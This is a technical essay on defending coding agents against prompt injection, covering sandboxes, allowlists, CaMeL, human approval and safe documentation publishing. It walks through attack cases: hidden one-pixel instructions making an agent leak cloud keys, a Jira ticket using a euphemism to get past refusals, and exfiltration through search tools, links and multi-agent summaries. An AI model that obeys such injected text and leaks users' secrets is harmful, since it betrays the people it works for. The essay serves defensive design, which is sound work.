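The optimistic view is that better training makes the risk manageable. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate is about one eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same kind of test, and OpenAI expects further gains from training stronger attackers. Since Nasr and colleagues' study, laboratories have begun to use adaptive attackers routinely. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes using them to find and fix weaknesses in a browser agent before criminals found them. No company expects training to be enough on its own, and OpenAI combines it with monitoring and other safeguards.

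Sceptics reply that a filter that misses some attacks isn't a security boundary, because a boundary has to hold however often someone tries to cross it. The standard defence against SQL injection meets this test, but no training method for language models does yet. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Failure rates have since fallen, but his objection stands unless they reach zero.

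A filter that stops 99.79% of random accidents is excellent, but the same rate doesn't make a system secure against attackers, who search for the remaining 0.21%. Lowering the success rate of attacks still makes them harder, and many attackers will give up or look for an easier target.

How much a failure rate matters depends on the damage one successful attack could do. A rate of 0.21% may be acceptable for an agent that edits a copy of a public project and has no passwords or outside connections, but a single successful attack could be a disaster if the agent holds the shop's payment keys. OpenAI's March guidance, as Penligent summarises it, advises designers to limit the damage an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it.

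## Limiting what an agent can read and do

A harness can limit the damage from a bad page without recognising that the page is bad. If it refuses connections to unknown servers, injected instructions can't make the agent send a key to one, however well they are worded. Repeated attempts don't weaken this rule, but it also blocks some legitimate work and can't determine whether a tutorial is correct.

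### Restricting the sources

The simplest restriction is a list of allowed sites. Developers who use Anthropic's fetch tool can limit it to chosen domains. In *Claude API*, Willison (2025) considers this a much stronger protection than the tool's other rules. In the payment example, limiting the agent to the payment company's site would exclude all three blog posts, but the agent would again reach the login form and would probably answer from memory.

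An allowed site can also carry text written by strangers. For example, a rule that allows GitHub's domain allows access to public pages from any account there, not just the payment company's.

Even a company's internal systems can contain outside text. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which customers' emails automatically became tickets in Jira, where a company's programmers track their work. One ticket told any agent reading it to find a "rotten apple" in the project and send it to a web address. The attacker used that phrase for a login token because models often refuse to steal login tokens. When a developer asked the coding agent Cursor to look at the ticket, the agent followed the instruction at least some of the time.

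Some harnesses use stored copies of pages instead of fetching live ones. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains, which OpenAI says reduces exposure to injections. The request doesn't go to the attacker's server, so the attacker can't respond with a page written for that agent or collect a secret hidden in the address. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. The index may have copied an injection along with the page. A stored copy may also be out of date, which matters if a product's maker has just corrected the manual.

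An agent can avoid the web by reading documentation on the user's own disk. An installed package contains the code that will run, usually with descriptions of its functions, so an agent that reads it learns about the right version. It might find the payment library's signature check there even though the stale post omits it. But this works only after someone has chosen the package, and a criminal who publishes a package also controls what its documentation says.

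Requiring the agent to disclose its sources gives the user a chance to notice a bad page, though it doesn't keep the page out. The harness can report sources more reliably than the model because it handles every fetch and can list the addresses, but the list wouldn't show which page supplied a particular line of code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend tracing an agent's actions to the data behind them, but warn that this is hard to do reliably and that users may ignore the information if it is tedious to review.

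### Current defaults

Coding agents differ a good deal in what they restrict by default. Much depends on whether they run commands in a sandbox, an enforced boundary that limits which files and servers a program can reach.

| Tool | Web access by default | Where commands run by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Live pages, under permission rules | On the user's machine, with the sandbox off |
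| Codex on the user's machine | OpenAI's stored search index | In a sandbox, usually limited to the project folder, with no network access |
| Codex cloud | No general internet access once setup has finished | On OpenAI's servers; setup scripts run first, with full internet access |
| OpenClaw | Live pages | On the machine that hosts OpenClaw, unless the user turns on separate containers |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Agent internet access* describe the Codex settings, and Sophos describes OpenClaw's containers. The setup stage in Codex cloud is a weak point because the internet connection is still open. If a malicious package is already on the project's list of required software, a setup script could install it during this stage.

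Claude Code users can turn on the sandbox with one command, but it covers only shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic, WebFetch and WebSearch run outside it and follow permission rules instead. The sandbox can therefore stop a hijacked command from reaching an unapproved server, but it doesn't keep a bad page out of the context window.

OpenAI describes stricter rules for its own use of Codex. It allows only stored search results, blocks unwanted destinations, and requires approval before Codex connects to an unfamiliar domain.

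### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In June 2025, Willison described what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find a secret and send it to the attacker. The shop's agent can already read the shop's keys and connect to the internet, so it has all three as soon as it opens the blog post.

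A demonstration against Antigravity, Google's programming tool, was very similar to the payment example. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor published a fake guide to connecting software to an Oracle product. The guide contained instructions, hidden in one-pixel type, for the agent to collect the user's cloud keys and some code, then open a web address containing both, supposedly to "visualize" the project.

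Antigravity had two rules that should have prevented the theft. The first stopped the agent's file tools from opening the file with the keys, but this was of little use because Gemini could still print the file from the command line, and did. The second limited the agent's browser to approved sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it.

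Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent such theft is to remove one of the three ingredients, and that the agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. It can still be hard to find every way an agent can send data out. In another demonstration, hidden text in a PDF made an agent in Notion, a note-taking service, put client data into a web address and pass it to the search tool. The tool accepted web addresses as well as queries, so it sent the data to the attacker.

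Fetching web pages can also leak data. Anthropic's fetch tool rejects addresses that the model makes up, but it accepts addresses from pages it has already fetched. An attacker could in principle publish a page with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet, then have the agent spell out a short password by opening the links for its letters in order.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule that covers more than theft. Until someone can reliably detect injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

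- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task requires an agent to read untrusted content, access sensitive systems or data, and make changes or communicate externally, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent works on a company's production systems. It needs both access and the power to make changes, so its designers filter what it reads by author. In another, a web research agent can read anything and send requests anywhere, but it runs in a browser without the user's logins.

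Meta also allows an agent to switch during a session. The shop's agent could read tutorials while it has no keys, then lose its connection before it gets the keys. The injected paragraph would still be in its context window, but the agent couldn't send the configuration file anywhere then. It might still write code that sends the file later, when the shop runs the program on its own server.

The false post exposes a larger gap in the rule, which allows an agent with no private data to read untrusted pages and change the project. The agent can then add the criminal's package to the list of required software, and the theft happens when the finished shop runs with its real keys. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't enough to prevent agent mistakes or misinformation in an agent's answers.

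### A coding assistant with less and less freedom

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three increasingly strict designs for a coding assistant that can read online documentation, install packages and publish code changes. Any page or package the assistant reads could hijack it.

| Design | Cost in usefulness | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted assistant | None | Outside text can make it write insecure code, install malware or leak data |
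| The user confirms sensitive actions, such as installing a package | The user has to keep approving actions, which defeats much of the purpose of automation | The assistant can hide the harmful step in its code |
| Only trusted documentation and code for sensitive actions | Usability is "significantly limited" | Security depends on how well the designer chose the sandbox and tools |
| Only a formal description of other people's software | The assistant sees no explanations or examples | An injection would have to survive a strict format |

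The second design can fail even if the user reads every request. A hijacked assistant could edit the program to load a malicious package, without trying to install it. The program then fails because the package is missing, and the user installs it to fix the error.

In the last design, a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the outside documentation and converts it into a list of functions and their inputs, with limits such as 30 characters for each name. The main model receives only this list, which leaves an attacker little room for a persuasive instruction.

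For the payment library, the list might include a function called "verify_signature" but omit the manual's instruction to call it for every message. The assistant would be well protected from the hidden paragraph, but it could easily leave out the check, as the stale post did. A false package name is also short enough to fit in such a list, because strict formatting limits what an attacker can write but doesn't ensure that it is true.

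### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, develops the separation between the two models into a complete system. In Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the example is a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

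1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return text in the form of an email address.
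4. The interpreter stores the result with tags, known as capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the result inherits these tags.
5. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy requires a trusted recipient and this address isn't one, it blocks the message or asks the user.

An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the email. The tags deal with a less obvious attack, in which an injection makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then run as written but use the attacker's address as the recipient. Willison's earlier design, from 2023, also separated the two models but was still vulnerable to this attack.

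A coding agent built this way could write a program that reads a tutorial, extracts the package name and installs the package. A policy that required the name to come from a trusted source would block the criminal's package, but it would also block the real one if its name came from the same kind of page. The user would have to approve the package, or it would have to be on a list of approved packages.

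### What CaMeL costs

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that CaMeL completes 67% of these tasks and argue that many failures come from treating all outside data as equally risky.

Later tests support that explanation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports three runs of each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With the security policies off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model, and no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks (about 30%) across all four areas, and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. The paper's own system completed 59 tasks. *SecureClaw*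 had to adapt CaMeL to its test setup, which may account for some of CaMeL's loss.

The fixed plan itself also reduces how many tasks agents complete. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) turned the policies off and ran five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models are probably better at writing a complete program before they have seen any data.

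This is harder still for computer-use agents, which work by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model had to write a program with branches for everything the screen might show, including cookie notices. The programs averaged 213 lines, and the approach kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. A coding agent has a similar problem, since it normally runs a program, reads the error message and then decides what to change. CaMeL could make coding agents much worse at programming, but these tests don't measure that loss.

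CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as an undefended agent, and 2.73 times as many output tokens. It can also waste work, because the interpreter checks a policy only when it reaches the relevant step, so a task may be blocked at its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the program before it runs and asking the model to repair it if it would break a policy.

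Whether these limits are worth adding depends on the model and the attacker. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues built, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. A company using GPT-5.5 would therefore be adding CaMeL to protect against stronger attacks than those in the benchmark, which attackers who adapt to their target could probably produce.

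An agent can recover some of the lost usefulness by trusting selected outside data. *The LLMbda Calculus* tested another agent, Randori, whose plan can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. This feature is safest when the outside data can only determine which item is picked from a short fixed list, because an attacker can then at worst cause the wrong item to be picked. For a coding agent, the list could be the company's approved packages.

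### What CaMeL lets through

CaMeL controls an agent's actions and the data used in them, but it doesn't check whether an answer is true. If the user asks whether the payment library supports refunds, the quarantined model may return a false answer based on a false page, and the interpreter can display it without breaking any rule. Tallam and Miller also note that a summary could repeat an attacker's instruction to a human reader, who might follow it.

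Both successful attacks on Randori exploited a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and pay whoever was named in it. The attacker had replaced the file with his own payment request. CaMeL's developers excluded this kind of attack from the threats they meant to stop, because the user did ask the agent to follow the document. A developer who tells an agent to "set up the library as this tutorial describes" is also asking it to follow a document.

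An open-ended request can undo the separation between plan and data. One banking task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so an attacker could choose the agent's actions through the file. This happened with the policies off, which suggests that policies matter most for the open-ended instructions that programmers like to give.

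An attacker can also influence which of a program's existing branches runs. Foerster and colleagues used an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The agent's plan said to close any cookie notice, so it clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

Finally, CaMeL's protection may fail when one agent passes work to another. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent summarised data about job applicants and a second sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the data ended up in the summary. The second agent treated everything it received as its user's request, so it also emailed the data to an outside address, even though both agents had used CaMeL correctly. When the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels, none of their attacks succeeded.

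### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is less precise than CaMeL, but it lets a coding agent work as it normally does. Its limits apply regardless of why the agent runs a command. Anthropic explains that a limit on files stops a hijacked agent from altering sensitive system files, while a limit on network connections stops it from sending secrets away. Each limit partly depends on the other, because a program with network access can leak any file it can read, and one that can edit system files may be able to remove the network limit.

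The hard part is deciding which connections to allow. With the network off, pip can't download the payment library, so the developer has to allow connections to PyPI, which also lets the agent download the criminal's package. If the package searches for keys while the agent tests it, the sandbox can stop it from sending them to his server. But the developer will eventually run the finished shop outside the sandbox, where the package can try again.

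Attackers can also receive stolen data through commonly used sites. In Noma's ContextCrush demonstration, the agent sent the victim's passwords to a repository that the attacker controlled, and few programmers would want to block a site where they keep their own code. Lists of trusted domains also go out of date. Willison describes an attack on a Salesforce agent whose security settings still listed an expired domain as trusted. The researchers bought the domain and received the stolen data there.

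Keeping valuable secrets away from the agent avoids much of this difficulty. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. If the payment company offers test keys, the shop's agent could use those, and a thief who stole them would gain very little.

Sandboxes can also have flaws. OpenClaw's documentation, as quoted by Sophos, describes its containers as "not a perfect security boundary". They still limit what a hijacked agent can reach, which is considerably safer than running commands with all the user's permissions.

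### Limits on installation

A company can keep its own registry of reviewed packages and block connections to any other registry. The agent then couldn't install the criminal's package, whatever name it typed. This is one of the few protections that would stop the false post's attack outright, because it doesn't depend on what the post contains. Developers would have to wait for someone to review each new package they need. The block should apply to the network connection and not just to pip's settings, since Bagmar and Saraf's build-file attack changed those settings without notifying the user.

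Pinning a package means requiring an exact version, so that a new release isn't installed automatically. A project pinned to an earlier litellm release would not have picked up the malicious one in March. But pinning also keeps old security holes in place, so someone has to keep the pinned version up to date.

A waiting period would have kept out the malicious litellm releases, but it does little against a misspelled package that the criminal registered long before he published his post. A hook such as YUL or Bagmar and Saraf's can enforce rules on versions and sources before each installation.

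### Human approval

Nearly every design above asks the user when its rules don't determine what to do. This assumes the user will read the question and know the answer. Anthropic gives "approval fatigue" as a reason to use a sandbox instead of asking about every command, and says sandboxing greatly reduces the number of approval prompts.

The invented figures from the start of the risk calculation show why it is hard to stay attentive when approving requests. If agents take two harmful actions in 1,000 tasks, and each task produces five requests for approval, then two in every 5,000 requests are for harmful actions. A developer who assigns 50 tasks a week would see 250 requests a week and a harmful one about every ten weeks. By then, the developer would have approved about 2,500 harmless requests and learned to assume that requests are safe to approve.

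Evidence that people stop paying attention comes mostly from other settings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on mental fatigue and app privacy notices, which suggests that people may not read prompts they find annoying. They also cite work showing that experts often ignore useful advice from algorithms, while lay users often rely on it too much. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. None of this shows how often programmers approve an agent's harmful commands, though there is little reason to expect them to avoid similar mistakes.

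Asking the user for approval less often should help. Tallam and Miller, who work for a company that sells AI security, propose that the agent read low-risk data freely, ask for quick confirmation before changing the user's own files, and get stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. Installing a package belongs in the last group because its code may run immediately.

The content of the question also matters, since "Run pip install?" gives the user almost no information. A prompt that showed the package's age, its download count and the page that recommended it would give the user the kind of evidence that stopped the engineer at Softjourn. The harness should take the age and download count from the registry, since a hijacked model could misreport them.

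Some harnesses, such as Claude Code in Auto mode, now let a model review the agent's requests in the user's place. OpenAI uses automatic review for its own Codex work. This prevents user fatigue, but an attacker may be able to fool the reviewing model.

### Whether to use such agents at all

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check other people's code for security problems. Instructions planted in that code made the agents run malicious commands on the user's machine, despite existing safeguards. AI Now doesn't think human oversight solves the problem either, because people under time pressure approve too much.

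OpenAI's official guidance accepts the use of agents under supervision. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify whom an agent acts for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. For Codex in the cloud, OpenAI advises users to allow only the domains and request methods they need, and always to review the agent's work and its log. OpenAI sells these agents, so it has an interest in calling the risk manageable. But its default settings for Codex are consistent with the advice, since users have to turn on network access themselves.

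The two positions differ mainly over how much damage is acceptable. AI Now is mostly concerned with national security and critical infrastructure, where one successful attack could be a disaster, and its advice is sound there. Applied to all programming, the advice would rule out nearly every coding agent that reads the web. Such a ban is hard to justify for an agent that works on a throwaway copy of a public project and has no access to secrets.

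The shop falls in between, and it could reasonably split the job between two agents. The first, with no keys and no access to the shop's files, would search the web and propose a package and version. A person would check that proposal against the payment company's own account on the registry. The second agent, in a sandbox with test keys and a connection only to approved packages, would write the code from the installed library's documentation. An attacker using the injected paragraph could then steal almost nothing, and the false package would be installed only if the person's check missed it. However, these restrictions wouldn't stop the second agent from leaving out signature verification if the library's documentation doesn't say that shops must do it.

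## Publishing official documentation that agents can use safely

If the payment company's documentation doesn't mention signatures, a sandbox can't make the shop's second agent verify them, but the company can fix the documentation. The company also decides whether agents can read its documentation, and making it readable removes a common reason for them to open a stranger's blog. But agents and users tend to trust what a company publishes, so a mistake there can do more harm than the same mistake in a blog post.

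### Remedies and the failures they prevent

Most of the 23 checks in Carey's spec address a particular way that agents fail to get documentation. The table lists the main ones.

| What goes wrong | Remedy | Standard for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The page requires a login | Open the reference pages, or offer another way in | Sampled pages return their text without a login |
| The text appears only after a program runs in the browser | Include the text in the server's first response | The response contains the page's own headings and paragraphs |
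| Menus and styling code crowd out the text | Serve a Markdown version of each page | Under 50,000 characters |
| The index is too long to read in one fetch | Publish a short main index that links to one for each product | Under 50,000 characters per index |
| The agent recalls an old address | Keep addresses stable, or redirect within the same host | No redirects that need JavaScript or lead to another host |
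| A missing page looks like a real one | Return a proper 404 error | Invented addresses produce an error code |
| The Markdown version falls behind the HTML | Compare the two regularly | Less than 5% of the HTML's content missing |
| Agents receive an old stored copy | Limit how long copies may be kept | Under an hour, or a check for changes before reuse |

Tools with lower limits, such as MCP Fetch at its default setting, may still cut a page that meets these standards.

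Agents also need a way to find the Markdown versions. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode request Markdown whenever they fetch a page, but most agents don't. Carey therefore recommends that every page have a line near the top pointing to the llms.txt index and mentioning the Markdown versions, if there are any.

Carey suggests using styling to hide this line from human readers of HTML pages. Attackers hide injections the same way, so a harness that removes or flags invisible text could easily treat the publisher's pointer as an attack. *The /llms.txt file, v2* (Howard, 2024, revised August 2026), the proposal behind the format, recommends link tags in the page's code instead. Some fetch tools may discard those tags, so a short visible line is probably the best choice.

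A company can also include documentation in the package itself. Mysten Labs' *LLM Documentation* describes this approach for the company's Sui software kit, in which every package includes a folder of Markdown pages and an index. Agents can read these pages only after installing the right package, so the install command still needs to be on an open page.

*How to Make Your Docs Agent-Ready* (Datta, 2026) describes how Prisma, a database software company, repaired its documentation. Prisma cut its llms.txt file from about 116,000 characters to about 7,000 by moving the page lists into separate indexes. A second file, containing the full documentation, had about 2,500 links that worked only on the website. Prisma now runs a program on every proposed change to check file sizes, links and pointers.

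Prisma's experience also shows why a publisher shouldn't rely on a single score. Mintlify's audit tool eventually gave the site 100 out of 100, but its report still listed two failed checks. Prisma had tried to fix both and didn't learn that the fixes hadn't worked until it ran the audit again.

### Two experiments

Shah ran a benchmark for Mintlify after a complaint that Claude Code kept requesting pages that didn't exist. Mintlify had been giving agents Markdown pages without the navigation menu, so the agents guessed the addresses of other pages. Using Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5, Shah compared four ways to serve the same documentation: HTML, plain Markdown, Markdown with a link to llms.txt, and Markdown with the whole llms.txt copied into every page.

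Adding the link reduced requests for missing pages by about 90%. Plain Markdown was arguably the worst format, because the agents guessed even more wrong addresses than they did with HTML. Copying the whole index into each page worked as well as the link but used more tokens. The link also reduced requests for missing pages with three other models, from 2.11 to 0.08 per task with Opus 4.8, from 1.13 to zero with Fable 5, and from 6.79 to 0.02 with GPT-5.6.

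Accuracy was in the mid-to-high 90s in all four formats, so the link saved time and money but hardly changed how often the answers were correct. However, Mintlify hosted all 20 sites, and the agents could evidently read them in every format. The result therefore doesn't show how much accuracy improves when a publisher opens a manual that agents couldn't read before.

The second experiment comes closer to that question. Vercel's *Make your site readable by AI agents* (2026) describes a test that the web hosting company ran with Ora, a firm that studies how agents use websites. They served one documentation site in 19 configurations and had two programs, only one of which could run JavaScript, look for planted answers on five topics, for a total of 190 attempts.

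In 16 configurations, both programs found every answer. Two others returned a 403 error to agents, and neither program found any answers. In the last configuration, the answer appeared only after JavaScript ran, so the simpler program missed it every time. Adding an llms.txt file or Markdown copies made no difference. A publisher should therefore first make sure that agents can reach the page and that the server's response contains the page's text.

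Vercel and Ora also traced 1,033 agent runs on 25 sites. In 82.5% of the runs they scored, they could trace the answer to a page the agent had fetched, and 47% of those answers came from documentation pages. These figures may not hold for the web in general, because six sites accounted for two thirds of the runs. The six included Ora's own site and monday.com, a customer quoted in Ora's *Making the world ready for agents*. Vercel is also an Ora customer.

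All three companies sell services related to what they tested, but some of their results don't help their sales. Shah found that Markdown alone didn't solve the problem, and Vercel and Ora found that extra files for agents didn't improve retrieval. Both teams also published their data.

Neither experiment measured security. Shah measured accuracy and efficiency, while Vercel and Ora measured retrieval and where the answers came from. The researchers did not plant malicious pages, look for flaws in the agents' code, or check what the agents installed.

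Official examples need to be safe because agents often copy from them. In Vercel's data, 73 of the 119 runs in which the answer included code (61%) had at least one line copied exactly from a page on the site. If the payment company's sample code leaves out the signature check, many agents will probably leave it out too.

### Documentation behind a login

Companies put documentation behind a login to protect intellectual property, enforce licences or comply with rules on access. Carey accepts these as legitimate reasons and lists six ways to help agents anyway, roughly from least to most work:

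1. Open the reference pages and keep sensitive material, such as internal architecture and pricing, behind the login.
2. Include documentation with the product.
3. Publish an index of the private pages, so the agent can ask the user to paste in the right one.
4. Let agents' tools sign in with an access token, as they do for private package registries.
5. Provide an MCP server that handles the login itself.
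6. Add a documentation command to a command-line tool that the developer has already signed in to.

The first option would probably suit the payment company best. If its library is on a public registry, anyone can download the code, so hiding the reference manual protects very little. At a minimum, the company could publish the exact package name, the install command, the current version and the rule about checking signatures. An agent would then no longer have to go to a blog first, and if it still did, it could use those facts to catch both the false post and the stale one.

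Some manuals are confidential, and the later options are better for those. An access token adds another secret that a hijacked agent might leak, while an MCP server can keep the login details out of the agent's reach. Either way, the private text enters the agent's context window, where an injected instruction could make an agent with internet access leak it. A company with very sensitive documentation may reasonably decide that agents shouldn't read it at all. It should tell its customers about that decision, because otherwise their agents may rely on blogs instead without telling them.

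Making documentation accessible won't help if the company's bot filter still blocks agents. Vercel warns that these filters often rely more on where a request comes from than on how it identifies itself, so a test from an employee's laptop can be misleading. The company can check its server logs to see whether real agents are getting through.

### Files that people don't read

A company's customers will usually notice a mistake on its home page, but few people ever open its llms.txt. Common Crawl found that 1.43% of the llms.txt files it examined contained traces of a chatbot's output, most often an unfilled placeholder such as "[Insert company name]". Anyone who read one of those files before publishing it would probably have noticed the leftover text.

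Common Crawl cites an Ahrefs study in which 97% of llms.txt files received no requests. But in the runs that Vercel and Ora traced, agents reached an llms.txt file in 329 of 1,033 cases (32%), usually through a link, and took the final answer from the file in 120 of those. A false sentence in the file could therefore reach users even if the agent opened no other page.

The version for agents can also become different from the one people read. Suppose the payment company adds its signature rule to the HTML manual but forgets to update the Markdown copy. Human readers, including the company's staff, would see the rule, but agents would not. Carey's comparison might miss the omission because it passes a page when less than 5% of the content is missing. One paragraph in a long manual can be less than that. Generating both versions from the same source avoids most of this problem.

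An attacker could also alter the file. In June, the trade publication webhosting.today (2026) requested llms.txt from 736 hosting and infrastructure companies. Of the 589 that gave a clear answer, 110 had the file. None had signed it or published a checksum (a short code that shows whether a file has changed). Nine files were 150 KB or larger, more than most people would check by eye.

Plugins had generated 28 of the 110. An attacker who compromised one of those plugins could push an update that adds a sentence to every site using the plugin, recommending a malicious "migration tool." A malware scanner would find only ordinary text, and the change would look like a routine update.

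This attack remains hypothetical, and webhosting.today found no known case of a tampered llms.txt. Its claim that nobody is watching these files goes beyond its evidence, because an outside survey can't detect a company's internal monitoring. Common Crawl found only four genuine injections of the most serious kind in 584,107 files. Technically skilled people apparently placed all four to make a point.

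### What to audit

There is more evidence of mistakes in official documentation than of tampering. Schneier reported that the Pandex researchers found 120 official files that named packages or domains nobody had registered. A publisher can look for such mistakes by listing every outside package and domain named in its documentation and checking who controls each one.

| Item in the documentation | What to check |
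|---|---|
| Package name | Does it exist in the registry the command uses, and does the intended maker control it? |
| Domain | Who owns it, and when does the registration expire? |
| Install command | Which server does it download from, does it run a downloaded program, and does the version have a known vulnerability? |
| Link to code or copied documentation | Does the account belong to the project's maker? |

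The last question can matter even in a carefully written file. An example in Howard's proposal, taken from a real project's index, links to a partial copy of another project's manual on a personal GitHub account. The copy may be good, but the other project's maker doesn't control it.

An ordinary link checker isn't enough, because it only tests whether an address returns a page, and an attacker who has bought an expired domain can serve one. It also ignores package names in commands, because they aren't links.

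The audit should cover everything an agent can fetch, including code examples, Markdown copies and manuals for old versions. For example, Prisma removed its version 6 pages from the full-text file, but agents can still fetch all 191 of them individually. If the documentation names an unclaimed package, registering that name as well as correcting the text would protect people who use old copies.

A program like Prisma's could run these checks whenever someone edits the documentation. The checks also need to run on a schedule, because a domain can expire without any change to the page that mentions it. webhosting.today recommends setting an alert for every change to llms.txt and rereading the file after each plugin update.

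### What a digital signature would prove

To sign a document, a publisher uses a private key to produce a code that matches only that exact text. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check the code. If it matches, someone with the private key signed the text and nobody has changed it since.

Digitally signing the manual would protect against an intruder who edits it on the company's web server, provided the private key is stored elsewhere. The secure connection that agents already use doesn't protect against such edits, because it only secures a page on its way from the server to the reader.

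A signature can't show that the text is correct or safe. The companies whose files named unregistered packages could have signed those files with valid signatures. A signature on last year's manual also stays valid after the payment company changes its rules, unless the signed text includes an expiry date.

An attack on signed software has already shown these limits. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds, reports that on 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. They had inserted code into TanStack's automated build system and stolen the token it used to prove its identity, so the malicious files carried valid signed records that named the right project and build process. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that such a record "does not guarantee the package has no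 malicious code".

SLSA argues that a build system with stricter separation between jobs would have blocked this attack. The same applies to documentation, which companies often build and publish automatically. If an attacker can change the text before the system signs it, the signature makes the false version look more trustworthy.

The llms.txt proposal does not include signatures or other integrity checks. The August revision, summarised in *Changes* (2026), dealt with how agents find the files and which pages each file covers. Under the revision, agents should also prefer the most specific file, so an intruder with write access to only one folder could place an llms.txt there that overrides the main one for that folder.

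Evil Martians' *Ship agent skills like packages* describes a draft format from Cloudflare for publishing agent skills, which lists a digest (a kind of checksum) for each file. The digest can reveal that a file has changed, but an intruder who controls the whole site can replace both. Deforth (2026), in *Agentic Reasoning Protocol (ARP)*, proposes tying signatures to a company's domain records, which an intruder on the web server might not be able to change. This proposal was an individual's draft with an expiry date of 20 October 2026.

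These schemes would work only if the agent's harness checked signatures and had a rule for handling missing ones. A publisher would need others' help to arrange that, but it can check its package names and domains today.
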